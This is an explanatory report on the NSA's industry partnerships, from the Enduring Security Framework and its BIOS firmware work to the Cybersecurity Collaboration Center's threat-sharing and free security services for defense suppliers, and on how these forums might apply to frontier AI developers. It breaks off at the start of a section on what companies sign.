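# The NSA's industry forums, from the Enduring Security Framework to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and their fit for AI developers

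## What are the NSA's industry forums, and why does a spy agency run them?

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Since 2008 it has also run closed partnerships with private companies, in which its analysts and the companies' engineers share information about foreign hackers and work out defenses together. The oldest is the Enduring Security Framework (ESF), a working group of executives, engineers and officials. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC), which opened in 2020, is much larger and deals mainly with suppliers to the US military. It includes a center for the security of artificial intelligence.

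For most of that time the partners were technology and defense companies. By 2026 the agency was also courting the companies that build the most capable AI models. In a December 8 statement quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA said it was working with AI companies to defend them against foreign spies "actively targeting" their technology and people.

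### Spying and protecting

The standard description at the end of NSA press releases lists two missions under cryptology, the making and breaking of codes (NSA, 2026). One is foreign signals intelligence, which means intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign networks to learn what other governments and groups are doing. The other is cybersecurity, centered on protecting national security systems, which are the government systems used for classified information, intelligence work and the command of military forces and weapons.

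The agency has real power over those systems. Its director is also their "National Manager," and in fiscal 2024 the manager's office issued eight emergency directives and three binding operational directives to the people who run the systems, according to NSA's *Cybersecurity Year in Review 2024*. The agency also makes the keys and codes for military radios, satellites and nuclear command. It is now moving such equipment to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, and in 2026 it announced measures that widened the effort (NSA 2026).

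The NSA's protective mission involves private companies because they build most of what needs protecting. In fiscal 2024, the NSA certified 72 commercial components for use in national security systems. Weapons come from the defense industrial base, the more than 100,000 companies that design, make or supply what the US military uses. Many of these companies are small, and much of the information they hold is sensitive but unclassified, so it sits on ordinary office networks that the government neither owns nor manages. A foreign intelligence service that wants a missile's plans may not need to break into a classified system if a subcontractor keeps some of the drawings on its own server.

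Companies also see attacks that the agency cannot. The NSA can learn from foreign intelligence what a hacking group is after and what tools it is preparing, but the traces of a break-in are on the victim's machines or in the records of its cloud provider or security vendor. The CCC's website quotes its chief, Kristina Walter, as saying that industry "is just as important in painting our threat pictures" as other parts of the government.

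Much of the information that companies and the NSA share consists of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a domain name or a file fingerprint, that point to an intrusion. A company that finds an odd domain name in its logs may not know who is behind it, but the NSA might, from what it has collected abroad. Once analysts have tied the domain to a foreign hacking group, they can pass it to other companies, which then search their logs for it and block it.

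Indicators have limits, as the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon shows. The group entered US infrastructure networks and then "lived off the land", using tools already on the machines so that its activity looked like an administrator's routine work. That left little foreign software to fingerprint. The NSA says that it and industry partners identified the campaign in 2023, and that the CCC later helped a partner discover the group targeting a US cybersecurity company that supplies software to the military. The agency names neither company, and its own account is the only evidence for the story. Still, the agency and its partners would probably each have had difficulty finding the group alone.

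There is also the matter of reach. When the NSA tells a software maker about a zero-day, a flaw the maker did not know it had, one patch can protect every customer, including many the agency would never have contacted. (Its own spies can use such flaws too, which gives it a reason to keep some of them quiet.)

### What the agency may do at home, and who does the rest

The NSA's spying powers are directed abroad. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The agency has no general authority to watch private American networks for intruders, even foreign ones, and hackers can exploit this by renting servers inside the country and attacking from there. The agency can issue binding directives to the owners of national security systems, but it cannot order an ordinary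 company to fix its machines.

The NSA can do much more with a company's consent. It can warn the company about a threat, answer its questions and, for defense suppliers that sign up, provide security services directly. One service checks every domain a supplier's computers look up against a list of malicious domains, which the NSA enriches with its own intelligence, and blocks any matches. The agency could not impose that kind of filter on a private firm that hadn't asked for it.

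Three other parts of the government do neighboring work, and it is easy to mix them up.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads civilian cyber defense and has no spying mission. It looks after the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) handles domestic counterintelligence, which means finding and stopping foreign spies on US soil, and it can obtain warrants and make arrests. If a foreign service recruits an engineer at an AI company, the case belongs to the FBI, even if the NSA overheard something about it abroad. This matters for interpreting the NSA's December statement, in which the agency spoke of defending the companies' people as well as their technology.

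The Commerce Department's AI testing center, since 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), examines what AI models can do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing, with a mandate to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. The center is small for that role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and adds that it has no permanent leader and that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*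 (2026) reported a plan to move three of its senior officials there.

The word "unclassified" in CAISSI's mandate leaves room for the NSA. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency is taking a key role in the government's new voluntary program for testing models. The NSA may therefore now both advise an AI developer on its security and examine its products. The history of the forums is much more informative about the first role than the second.

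### The forums

The table lists the main bodies in order. It includes the Cybersecurity Directorate, which is an office rather than a forum, because the later centers developed within it.

| Date | Body | Who may join | What the parties exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2009 | Enduring Security Framework (ESF) | By invitation: information technology, communications and defense companies, along with government officials | Threat intelligence from the government, engineering knowledge from the companies; joint recommendations come out of it |
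| 2019 | Cybersecurity Directorate | NSA staff | Advice and warnings to government, industry and allies |
| 2020 | Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) | Large defense companies and their service providers, as partners; any company with a Pentagon contract or non-public Pentagon information, for free services | Indicators of compromise, threat intelligence and vulnerability assessments from the NSA; reports of malicious activity from the companies |
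| 2023 | AI Security Center, inside the CCC | Industry, national laboratories, universities and other agencies | Threat insights, findings about weaknesses in AI systems, advice on good practice |
| 2026 | Super Intelligence Security Center | As before, under a new name | As before |

The Enduring Security Framework (ESF) dates its founding to 2009. In October 2008, the NSA received the task of setting it up with the Department of Homeland Security, and its steering group of senior officials and chief executives first met in January 2009. Some of the early work concerned the firmware that starts a computer. Communications companies joined only in 2021. The NSA runs the forum's business as its secretariat, but is not its only government sponsor.

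On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October 20, the NSA's center was using the new name in its press releases. The term there covers AI of every kind, whereas AI researchers usually use it to mean machines that far exceed human ability.

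The CCC's place within the NSA may also change. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that the agency was replacing its directorates with five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. His sources expected the centers to be fully working by January 2027 but did not know where the CCC would end up.

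### What an AI company has to protect

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its most valuable possession is usually a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or the safeguards around the original service. Stealing weights normally takes a break-in or an insider, so people who defend missile designs would recognize the problem.

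Another threat is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The copier doesn't need the weights, and one or many ordinary customer accounts may be enough. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" Chinese distillation of American models, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026). Someone who asks a public service a large number of questions doesn't look much like a hacker in a contractor's network, so the same indicators may not catch both.

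The NSA's AI center takes some account of these dangers. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines AI security to include protecting training data and models from theft. But the AI center's stated purpose is the secure development and use of AI within national security systems and the defense industrial base. That description easily covers a developer that sells to the Pentagon, but it is a looser fit for a company whose model matters to national security mainly because a rival state would want it.

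### Voluntary, and by invitation

The ESF and the CCC are voluntary: a company can decline to join, or leave, without a legal penalty. Pentagon contracts impose security duties on suppliers, and a small contractor may feel that it has little choice about improving its defenses, but it can still turn down the NSA's help and buy protection elsewhere. Companies join mostly because the agency has information that nobody sells. Some executives presumably also find it awkward to refuse the government because it is a large customer.

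Press reports have raised doubts about whether AI developers' dealings with the NSA are voluntary. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened those dealings to "a secret regulatory regime". Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, explains that the phrase refers to NSA oversight of models not yet on the market. By that account, the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The Straits Times summarizes other press reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, and that AI labs were pausing their own work in that field under its pressure. In its December statement, apparently a response to such reports, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology". None of this is evidence that anyone forced a company to join the CCC, but a developer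 that depends on the NSA's goodwill for one purpose may find it harder to refuse the agency's requests for another.

The ESF is closer to invitation-only than the CCC as a whole. Officials and existing members decide who takes part, and they want companies whose products run inside many other organizations' networks. Outsiders learn little about the ESF's work. Its first publicly attributed product appeared in May 2021, more than twelve years after the steering group first met. One reason for the secrecy is that classified briefings can go only to people with security clearances. Another is that a company will probably speak more frankly about its own weaknesses when customers and reporters are not listening.

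By contrast, any company that meets the published conditions can apply for the CCC's free services. Applicants need a Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information, so a frontier AI developer with a contract would qualify on the same terms as a maker of aircraft parts. The CCC's closer partnerships, in which NSA and company analysts compare what they are seeing, depend on the NSA wanting the company as a partner.

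This secrecy makes the forums hard to judge from outside. The officials who run them and the companies that have chosen to stay are best placed to say whether they work. Does closed cooperation with an intelligence agency make companies harder to break into? If it does for defense suppliers, would it do the same for AI developers, whose most valuable asset is a file that foreign states would like to copy?

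## How did the Enduring Security Framework work, and what did its closed meetings produce?

In a booklet on its first 15 years, the Enduring Security Framework (ESF) gives two reasons for its founding. Concerns were growing around the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government panel that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Gordon England, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had also been holding informal roundtables with industry. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, pledged in a letter of intent to sponsor and oversee the ESF.

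The booklet leaves out which purchases had caused the concern, but the first project is consistent with that account. From October 2008 to December 2009, a panel examined how the United States could keep building state-of-the-art supercomputers despite foreign competition. That question concerned industrial strength more than hackers. The framework turned to hackers in 2010 because of a flaw in the software that starts a computer.

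Membership stayed small for a decade. The booklet's chart appears to show 13 industry members in 2010, 17 in 2014, 18 in 2018, 28 in 2021 and 34 in 2023, which roughly fits the booklet's statement that participation "almost tripled". Nearly half of the growth came between 2018 and 2021, when the communications companies joined. The starting figure is less certain. In a 2012 email, General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, wrote that "18 US CEOs" had launched the effort about three years earlier. Some companies may have dropped out by 2010, or Alexander may have been counting executives who came to the first meetings, while the chart shows formal members.

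### From chief executives to engineers and back

The ESF has three tiers. At the top, the Executive Steering Group sets the broad aims. Its members are the Deputy Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence and the member companies' chief executives. The Operations Group turns those aims into projects with a defined result. Its leaders include the directors of the NSA and CISA and chief technology officers from industry. Each project goes to a Working Panel of specialists from government and companies, who study a single topic and recommend defenses.

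The working group evidently also had some say in what the Operations Group above it would consider. CISA's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Agenda* (2024) for June 25 includes the item "Topics to Research for Operations Group Meeting".

Once a panel has finished, the work returns to the chief executives. Alexander wrote in his 2012 email that when the engineers had agreed on what to do, the ESF would arrange a classified briefing for the heads of key companies and "seek their commitment" to go ahead. Engineers from rival firms can agree that a product needs redesigning, but someone with authority over budgets has to approve the spending. Since the ESF is voluntary, a panel's work could easily have led to no action without this step.

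An NPR report carried by GBH (2012) describes the briefings. Chief executives from technology and defense companies came to Washington two or three times a year, and the government gave them a top-secret clearance that lasted one day. Officials told them about cyberweapons that could hit their companies, including some that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command had built for use against American adversaries. "We scare the bejeezus out of them," one government participant told NPR. Officials usually keep such weapons secret even from friendly companies, but they made an exception because they feared that another country could build the same weapons or that someone could steal the American versions.

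The fright seems to have worked on some of the executives. Richard Bejtlich, then chief security officer of the security firm Mandiant, told NPR that he knew of one chief executive for whom a talk with Alexander was "a life-changing experience", though he added that the man should have known about the threats already. Part of the value of a secret briefing may have been that it got busy executives to listen to what their own security staff could have told them.

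The Information later gave a similar account of top-secret sessions at NSA headquarters, based on interviews with six attendees and with other people briefed by participants. The visitors included executives from Google, Microsoft and Intel. The companies and the agencies each described how hackers had broken into their systems. The sessions went beyond warnings, as the executives also answered questions about how they would help the government in a major cyberwar.

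The official public record of these meetings is almost empty. CISA's *Cross-Sector Enduring Security Framework Working Group Executive Steering Group Agenda* (2019) covers a four-hour meeting on September 12 of that year. Between the opening and closing remarks, it lists "Defining the Problem", "Emerging Response", "Agenda for Strategic Action" and "Current Efforts", but it doesn't identify the problem.

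### The BIOS case

The ESF's best-known work concerned the BIOS (basic input/output system), the first program a computer runs when turned on. It sits on a chip on the main circuit board, gets the memory, disk and other hardware ready, and then starts the operating system. If someone fills that chip with garbage, the processor has no valid instructions to begin with, and the computer is "bricked". Reinstalling Windows doesn't help, because the computer can't get far enough to read a repair disk. The owner has to reprogram the chip with special equipment or replace it.

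This had happened before with a virus called CIH, or Chernobyl, which appeared in 1998 and began erasing BIOS chips in April 1999 on machines with one common Intel chipset. The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019) reproduces a page on BIOS threats, last edited in March 2012, from the US intelligence agencies' classified internal wiki. According to the page, CIH was essentially harmless by 2008 because newer computers used many different chipsets and modern operating systems no longer gave every program direct access to the hardware.

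Manufacturers make the BIOS rewritable so that they can fix bugs after a computer has left the factory. An attacker who already has administrator rights may be able to use the same update process to install their own code. In 2009 two researchers at Core Security Technologies showed at public conferences that they could insert code into a BIOS this way and control the PC at every start-up.

At one of the classified briefings in the spring of 2010, officials told the executives, "We can turn your computer into a brick," according to a participant who spoke to NPR. Several of NPR's sources said the warning came from research into a design flaw in American computers. Manufacturers had known about the flaw but had not realized that an attacker could use it to get into a machine and destroy it.

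The Working Panel on the BIOS ran from September 2010 to June 2011. By the ESF's account, it wrote requirements for protecting the BIOS on ordinary computers and servers, and extended them to the BIOS on network devices and to "option ROMs". These are small programs, stored on add-in parts such as graphics and network cards, that the BIOS runs during start-up. An attacker who finds the main chip locked might hide code in an option ROM instead.

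The panel also developed ways for a computer to report on the integrity of its firmware, so that an administrator could tell whether someone had altered it. According to the classified wiki page, analysts could not directly detect a BIOS infection on the Pentagon's main unclassified network, and would notice one only if the malicious code contacted its controllers. Some infections could survive an official BIOS update by hiding in unused space on the chip.

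Alexander's email names Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft as the main companies. Together they made most PC processors, a large share of PCs and the operating system that nearly all PCs ran. A fix that only one of them adopted would have left gaps. This is probably the best argument for having a forum, since the NSA could have warned each company separately but would have had trouble getting them to agree on a common design. In June 2012, a year after the panel officially ended, Alexander wrote that the group had completed the work "over the last 18 months". The companies may have spent the extra time putting the requirements into their products.

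The ESF never published the requirements under its own name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, published guidance on the same subject. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and Regenscheid, 2011) covered how manufacturers should guard the BIOS against unauthorized changes, and it came out two months before the ESF panel finished. *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* (Regenscheid, 2014) followed. The timing and subject suggest a connection, but there is no public evidence that the ESF's requirements influenced either document.

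### How much of the BIOS story can outsiders check?

In the largest claim made for this work, the booklet quotes Anne Neuberger, the ESF's first chief, as saying that "millions of laptops, computers, and servers were protected against an imminent threat."

The figure of "millions" is plausible because HP and Dell alone were selling tens of millions of computers a year, and any protection they built in as standard would soon have reached millions of them. NPR's sources confirmed that the manufacturers ordered a change to fix the flaw and that no damage occurred. However, neither the companies nor the government has published a list of affected models or a count of machines that received the fix. It is also unclear how many would have gotten better BIOS protection anyway, since researchers had already demonstrated the weakness in public and NIST was writing guidelines.

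The word "imminent" is harder to support. NPR's 2012 account did not mention a foreign plot. It said the danger came from American research, and that an adversary "could conceivably" have exploited the flaw. The claim of a foreign plot came in December 2013, when the NSA was under heavy pressure over Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks. Alexander and Debora Plunkett, the agency's head of cyberdefense, appeared on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. Plunkett said an NSA analyst had seen that a foreign state intended to develop and use a way to destroy computers, in an attack disguised as a software update. The Register (2013) reported that she also said the NSA had worked with computer manufacturers to close the hole. She would not name the country, but CBS said security experts briefed on the operation had told it the country was China.

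Plunkett also said that the attack "could literally take down the US economy", and many security specialists objected. InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* described a tepid response. Robert Graham, who runs a firm that tests companies' defenses, was much ruder in Errata Security's *How we know the 60 Minutes NSA interview was crap* (2013). He thought the story was probably based on a real event, but that CBS had distorted it so badly that its technical content was "gibberish". emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up* (2017) raised doubts again after an NSA report on the agency's disclosures became public.

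The classified wiki page is the best evidence on either side because it was not written for television. It partly supports the NSA. Analysts were taking BIOS attacks seriously in 2010, and the page mentions a version linked to China's military. Its reading list includes an October 2010 Defense Intelligence Agency article about the BIOS as a covert Chinese capability. The page also notes that a BIOS attack is easier to use for destruction than for spying, since code that doesn't quite suit the target machine will usually stop it from starting.

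But where the page discusses China's military, it mentions an interest in more persistent and stealthy spying, not a plan to disable American computers. The closest thing is the title of a September 2010 report about a probable contractor to the Chinese military, which had broken into networks in Taiwan and was developing "network attack capabilities". A wiki page with 809 recorded views may well have left out the most sensitive intelligence, so the lack of any such plan there doesn't show that Plunkett invented the plot. The evidence that an attack was about to hit the whole economy comes from a television interview. Most likely, there was a serious flaw and real Chinese interest in that kind of attack, and the manufacturers did fix something.

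Two weeks after the broadcast, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA itself planted back doors in the BIOS of computers it wanted to spy on.

### The other closed panels

The ESF published nothing under its own name until 2021. The booklet gives dates and a line or two on each panel that finished before then. The table leaves out the supercomputing and BIOS panels.

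| Dates | Subject | Result, by the ESF's account |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 to April 2013 | Mobile devices | Requirements for letting employees use their own phones and tablets on company networks: proof that the device is intact, protected storage, and isolation |
| February to October 2012 | Destructive malware and attacks that flood a network with traffic | Faster adoption of defenses already on the market |
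| August 2013 to September 2016 | Recovery from destructive malware | Detailed guidance and requirements for withstanding an intrusion and recovering quickly |
| December 2015 to December 2018 | Outsourced network services | A tool for assessing the risks of hiring another company to run network services |
| March 2017 to December 2019 | Risky vendors | Ways for government and industry to deal jointly with high-risk suppliers of software, products and online services |
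| September 2017 to December 2019 | Resilient time | Guidance on keeping computers' clocks reliable |

The last subject matters because networks depend on clocks that agree. Investigators use timestamps to order the events in a break-in, and computers check the time to decide whether a website's security certificate is still valid. Many systems take their time from GPS satellites, whose faint signals an attacker can jam or fake.

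In hindsight, the ESF seems to have chosen its subjects well. In August 2012, while the first malware panel was at work, attackers wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. After 2020, attacks on companies through their suppliers became a major worry for the whole industry. The ESF took up both subjects early, as one would hope of a group with access to secret intelligence.

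Most of the entries in the booklet are guidance or requirements, and it doesn't record how many companies adopted them. It also lists "accelerated implementation" of commercial defenses, which would be a real effect, but no one measured the speed before and after. The mobile panel is the only entry with much outside corroboration, which comes from Alexander's emails.

### How the invitations worked

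Jason Leopold of Al Jazeera America obtained the emails through a freedom of information request. His article *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA* (2014) presented them as signs of a cozier relationship than technology companies had admitted to after the Snowden leaks. The NSA had been unwilling to discuss the subject at all. The privacy group EPIC had earlier sued for records of the agency's work with Google after a Chinese break-in at the company, and the NSA had refused to confirm or deny that any existed (EPIC, *New Documents Reveal Close Ties Between NSA and Tech Companies*, 2014).

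On December 23, 2011, Alexander emailed Google's co-founder Sergey Brin about a meeting of the Executive Steering Group on January 19, to which Brin had already been formally invited. Alexander thanked him for the work of three Google employees, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, and said the meeting would review the past year and set targets for the next. Brin replied three weeks later that he looked forward to it and that Alexander had used an email address he didn't really check.

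On June 28, 2012, Alexander invited Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, to a four-hour session on August 8 at a secure site near San Jose airport (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). He explained that a group of mainly Google, Apple and Microsoft had recently agreed on core security principles for mobile devices. The next step was to brief a small group of chief executives on the threats and ask them to commit their companies. He called Google's help in designing and deploying the solutions "essential".

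Schmidt replied the same morning that he would be on the east coast and couldn't come. Brin also had a scheduling conflict, and Leopold could not establish whether anyone else from Google went. In this case, at least, a company's leaders could turn down the head of the NSA with a friendly two-line note. It is unclear how free a smaller company would have felt to do the same.

The emails also show how the ESF chose its guests. Alexander invited Schmidt because of Google's "prominence in the industry", and Google's Android was already the leading smartphone system. In the earlier email he had called Brin a key member of the defense industrial base, a loose use of the term for someone from a search and advertising company. A Google spokesperson told Leopold only that the company talked to experts, including some in government, to stay ahead of attacks.

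Jennifer Granick, then director of civil liberties at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, called information sharing between companies and the government "absolutely essential", but she objected that it was happening informally, with no known and transparent method for getting security information to the right people. A company outside Alexander's circle could not apply for the August briefing and probably had no way to know about it.

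### Is the ESF still active?

In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had provided the legal basis for the ESF's meetings. There is no public evidence that the ESF has met or published anything since.

The forum was busy until shortly before then. In February 2024, its members heard threat briefings from the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate and the FBI, and CISA's agenda for the day also lists a panel discussion on artificial intelligence. That July, the forum issued a paper on strengthening the US role in international technology standards (Smith, 2024, *NSA-CISA Security Framework Seeks to Boost US Leadership in Global Tech Standards*). In October, members spent an afternoon on subjects that included election security and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The last meeting with a public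 agenda was on December 5, 2024. According to CISA, it lasted 90 minutes and covered the "way forward" on quantum-resistant encryption and further topics for the ESF to consider, which suggests that members expected the forum to continue.

CISA has since archived the ESF's agendas, with a notice that the page is outdated because CIPAC ended. The NSA's page for the CCC describes the ESF in the present tense but is undated. By October 2026, the menu on the NSA's website listed the center's other programs but not the ESF. This omission is weak evidence that the ESF has ended, because the forum kept its work out of public view for twelve years and could presumably do so again.

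The Department of Homeland Security set up ANCHOR-CI, the successor to CIPAC, in mid-2026. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reports that ANCHOR-CI's council meetings will be closed to the public but that CISA must post an agenda for each one. If the ESF resumes under ANCHOR-CI, outsiders may at least learn when it meets.

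## How does the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center work with companies?

The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC) helps companies deal with intruders in their networks, and its analysts talk to companies' own analysts every day. A forum that briefs chief executives two or three times a year can persuade manufacturers to protect a chip, but it is little help to a company with an intruder in its network today. Anne Neuberger, the ESF's first chief, conceived the CCC in 2019 while running the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, according to CyberScoop's *‘No guns, no guards, no gates.’ NSA opens up to outsiders*. The center opened in December 2020.

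The NSA wanted the center mainly because of its blind spot inside the United States. "We can't see all of the dots," General Paul Nakasone, then its director, told Congress in March 2021. The month the center opened, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had hidden malicious code in a widely used network management program. Despite its foreign intelligence, the NSA had apparently missed the campaign, which the security firm FireEye discovered after finding the intruders in its own network.

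Before the center existed, the NSA usually sent its warnings to companies through other agencies. Morgan Adamski, the CCC's first chief, said in SIGNAL Media's *NSA Collaboration Center Cuts Cybersecurity Chaos* that this was sometimes fine, but the agency wanted its experts to talk directly with the people defending the networks, "because the conversation is really where the value is." Adamski explained in Carahsoft's *The Ongoing Quest for Cybersecurity* that the Pentagon gave the NSA authority to deal directly with defense suppliers and with the technology and security firms that serve them.

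Matthew Seligman, then the center's technical director, said in SC Media's *NSA’s Cybersecurity Collaboration Center marks a shift in spy agency’s public profile* that the law largely restricts the NSA's authority to national security systems and contractors. Within that group, the center first focused on companies working on encryption, space, weapons and nuclear systems, and on their largest service providers.

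The center is deliberately housed in an ordinary business park outside the NSA's fence, and about three-quarters of its 36,000 square feet is unclassified. CBS News' *Secretive NSA opens doors to new "collaboration center" as cyberthreats mount* noted its Wi-Fi, many windows and persimmon-colored chairs, all unusual for the agency. The ESF had to give executives a one-day security clearance before it could share classified information with them. The CCC mostly avoids this by removing the classified details before it shares information. Nakasone said the NSA normally worked with nothing below top secret, but since its partners all used unclassified networks, he asked, "why aren't we there, too?"

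### Large partners and small customers

The CCC works with companies in two ways. It trades intelligence with large defense companies and with the internet, cloud and security firms that serve them. It also gives small defense suppliers free security services and expects much less information from them in return. According to SIGNAL Media, about 100 of the CCC's roughly 850 partners were large businesses in early 2024.

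The NSA values the large firms for their reach. A security company with software on millions of computers can use one warning to protect all its customers, and it can search those computers for signs of an attack. Adamski named closer ties with "the biggest and best cybersecurity companies" as the center's first goal.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who ran a research team at the security firm SentinelOne, described the exchange to CyberScoop in 2022. He could write to an NSA analyst about a Chinese group he was studying, or the analyst might send him indicators of compromise and ask, "Are you seeing anything?" In his experience, earlier government programs had demanded everything a company knew and given nothing back. He was a frequent partner and not a neutral judge, but few people outside the agency have described these conversations publicly.

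A small supplier may have nobody who could search its logs for a suspicious domain. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Bailey Bickley, who leads the center's work to defend military suppliers, pointed out that about 80% of contractors are relatively small, according to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025). Padraic O'Reilly, a co-founder of the security firm CyberSaint, told CyberScoop that many small and medium-sized suppliers were not "mature enough" to use the center's intelligence. For them, a filter that automatically blocks a suspicious domain is more useful than a briefing about who registered it.

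### From a lead to a warning

Suppose an NSA analyst intercepts a foreign hacking group's communications and learns the address of a server the group plans to use. The analyst's report is top secret because it would reveal how the agency gets such information. A company needs only the address, which is harmless to publish on its own.

CCC staff first decide which partners could do the most with the lead, based on their skills, what they can observe and who their customers are. They then "sanitize" it, keeping the details a partner can act on and lowering the classification as far as possible. Adamski called this "a risky decision". If the hackers find that several companies blocked their new server before they used it, they may guess that someone is reading their messages.

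The center then sends the lead through a "collaboration channel", its term for an unclassified line of communication with one company or a whole sector. Many channels use ordinary office software such as Microsoft Teams, Slack or Amazon Chime, depending on what the partner's rules allow. Adamski said information now reached partners in minutes or hours, instead of the weeks or months it once took.

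The partner searches its records for the address. It might find that machines at two customers have contacted both the server and a domain the NSA hadn't known about. The partner reports this to the NSA, which can then search its foreign intelligence for the new domain. By then the center knows enough to warn the likely targets, and sometimes to publish an advisory with other agencies.

Real cases rarely follow that order, and companies often provide the first lead. In one case from the NSA's fiscal 2024 report, tips from several companies helped the agency discover hackers scanning defense suppliers' networks for machines with a known vulnerability. The center warned the suppliers before any detectable break-in. The center and its partners then found more of the servers and methods that the NSA attributed to hackers sponsored by China.

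In another case, a security company told the center about a campaign to trick employees of defense suppliers, and the center alerted the targeted companies. The NSA may have added little intelligence of its own, but it knew whom to call. A small supplier would also probably take a warning from the NSA more seriously than one from a security vendor it had never heard of.

The Volt Typhoon case, in which hackers targeted a supplier of military software, was probably the most serious in the report. An intruder who controls such a company could reach its customers by tampering with a software update, as the Russians did with SolarWinds. The NSA doesn't explain how the center helped its partner discover the activity, or how far the hackers got. Since the group left little software of its own to look for, the center probably described the hackers' habits, such as which commands they ran after getting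 in.

In 2021 the center also helped Microsoft fix flaws in Exchange, which many organizations use to run their email. NSA researchers look for flaws in commercial software that the government depends on. They found several in Exchange, and the agency reported them to Microsoft. The company issued fixes that April, a month after the news that Chinese hackers had used other Exchange flaws to break into tens of thousands of servers. NSA (2021) lists five critical Exchange flaws among the center's disclosures that year.

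The Exchange disclosures are a good example of what the NSA can do for companies, but it is less clear how much the center contributed to them. Adamski also credited the center with the disclosure of a serious Windows 10 flaw in January 2020. But that was nine months before her appointment and eleven months before the center opened, so the agency could evidently report flaws to Microsoft without it.

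### How the four free services work

A supplier can take all four services or just one. The Pentagon pays for them, and commercial providers run some of them.

**Protective DNS.** To open a website, a computer first looks up the site's domain name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address to connect to. A participating company sends these lookups to the Protective DNS service, which withholds the address if the name is on a commercial list of malicious domains or among the NSA's own indicators. If an employee clicks a link to one of these domains in a fraudulent email, the page is blocked. Malware already on a machine may also be unable to reach the hackers who control it.

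The filter only checks lookups that pass through it, so it misses malware that connects directly to a numerical address without a lookup. It may also miss a newly registered domain that is not on any list yet. The NSA's contribution seems to vary widely. Among more than 20 suppliers to US forces in Europe, its indicators accounted for 3.2 million of 3.4 million blocked threats in fiscal 2024. Across the whole program, they accounted for only about 3.5% of blocks, going by the totals in NSA's *National Security Agency Cybersecurity Services* (2024). The agency may have known an unusual amount about the hackers interested in the suppliers in Europe, or one infection that made repeated lookups may have produced most of their blocks.

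In **attack surface management**, the NSA and commercial scanners examine a company's systems from the outside, as a hacker would. They list every machine reachable from the internet, including ones the company may have forgotten, and look for known flaws. The company then gets a report that ranks the problems by urgency. Secret intelligence can help most with the ranking, because a moderate flaw that a foreign group is currently exploiting may matter more than a severe one that nobody is using.

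In fiscal 2024, for example, the center supported more than 50 carriers that move cargo and equipment for the military. It found that several had known software flaws that hackers were starting to exploit, and alerted them at once. Within hours, those carriers had patched their systems and confirmed that nobody had broken in.

**Threat intelligence collaboration.** The center sets up a secure channel with the company's analysts and sends them non-public intelligence about threats to defense suppliers. The company can ask questions and report what it finds. Of the four services, this one is the most similar to the exchanges that the large partners have. It also requires the most from the company, which needs someone who can read the reports and act on them.

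The NSA offers companies **autonomous penetration testing**. A penetration test is an authorized attack on a company's own network to find weaknesses. Skilled testers are expensive, so the NSA provides NodeZero, a commercial product from Horizon3.ai that uses AI to do much of the testing. NodeZero can start as an outsider or a malicious insider, with or without a stolen password. It then tries to move from machine to machine and reach sensitive data. After fixing a weakness, the company can rerun the attack to check that the fix works.

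The NSA added this service in fiscal 2024. Bickley told BizTech (2025) that the first 200 contractors ran more than 20,000 hours of tests. Horizon3.ai's chief executive said the program would grow to 1,000 companies in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program*.

### What a company signs, and what the NSA can see

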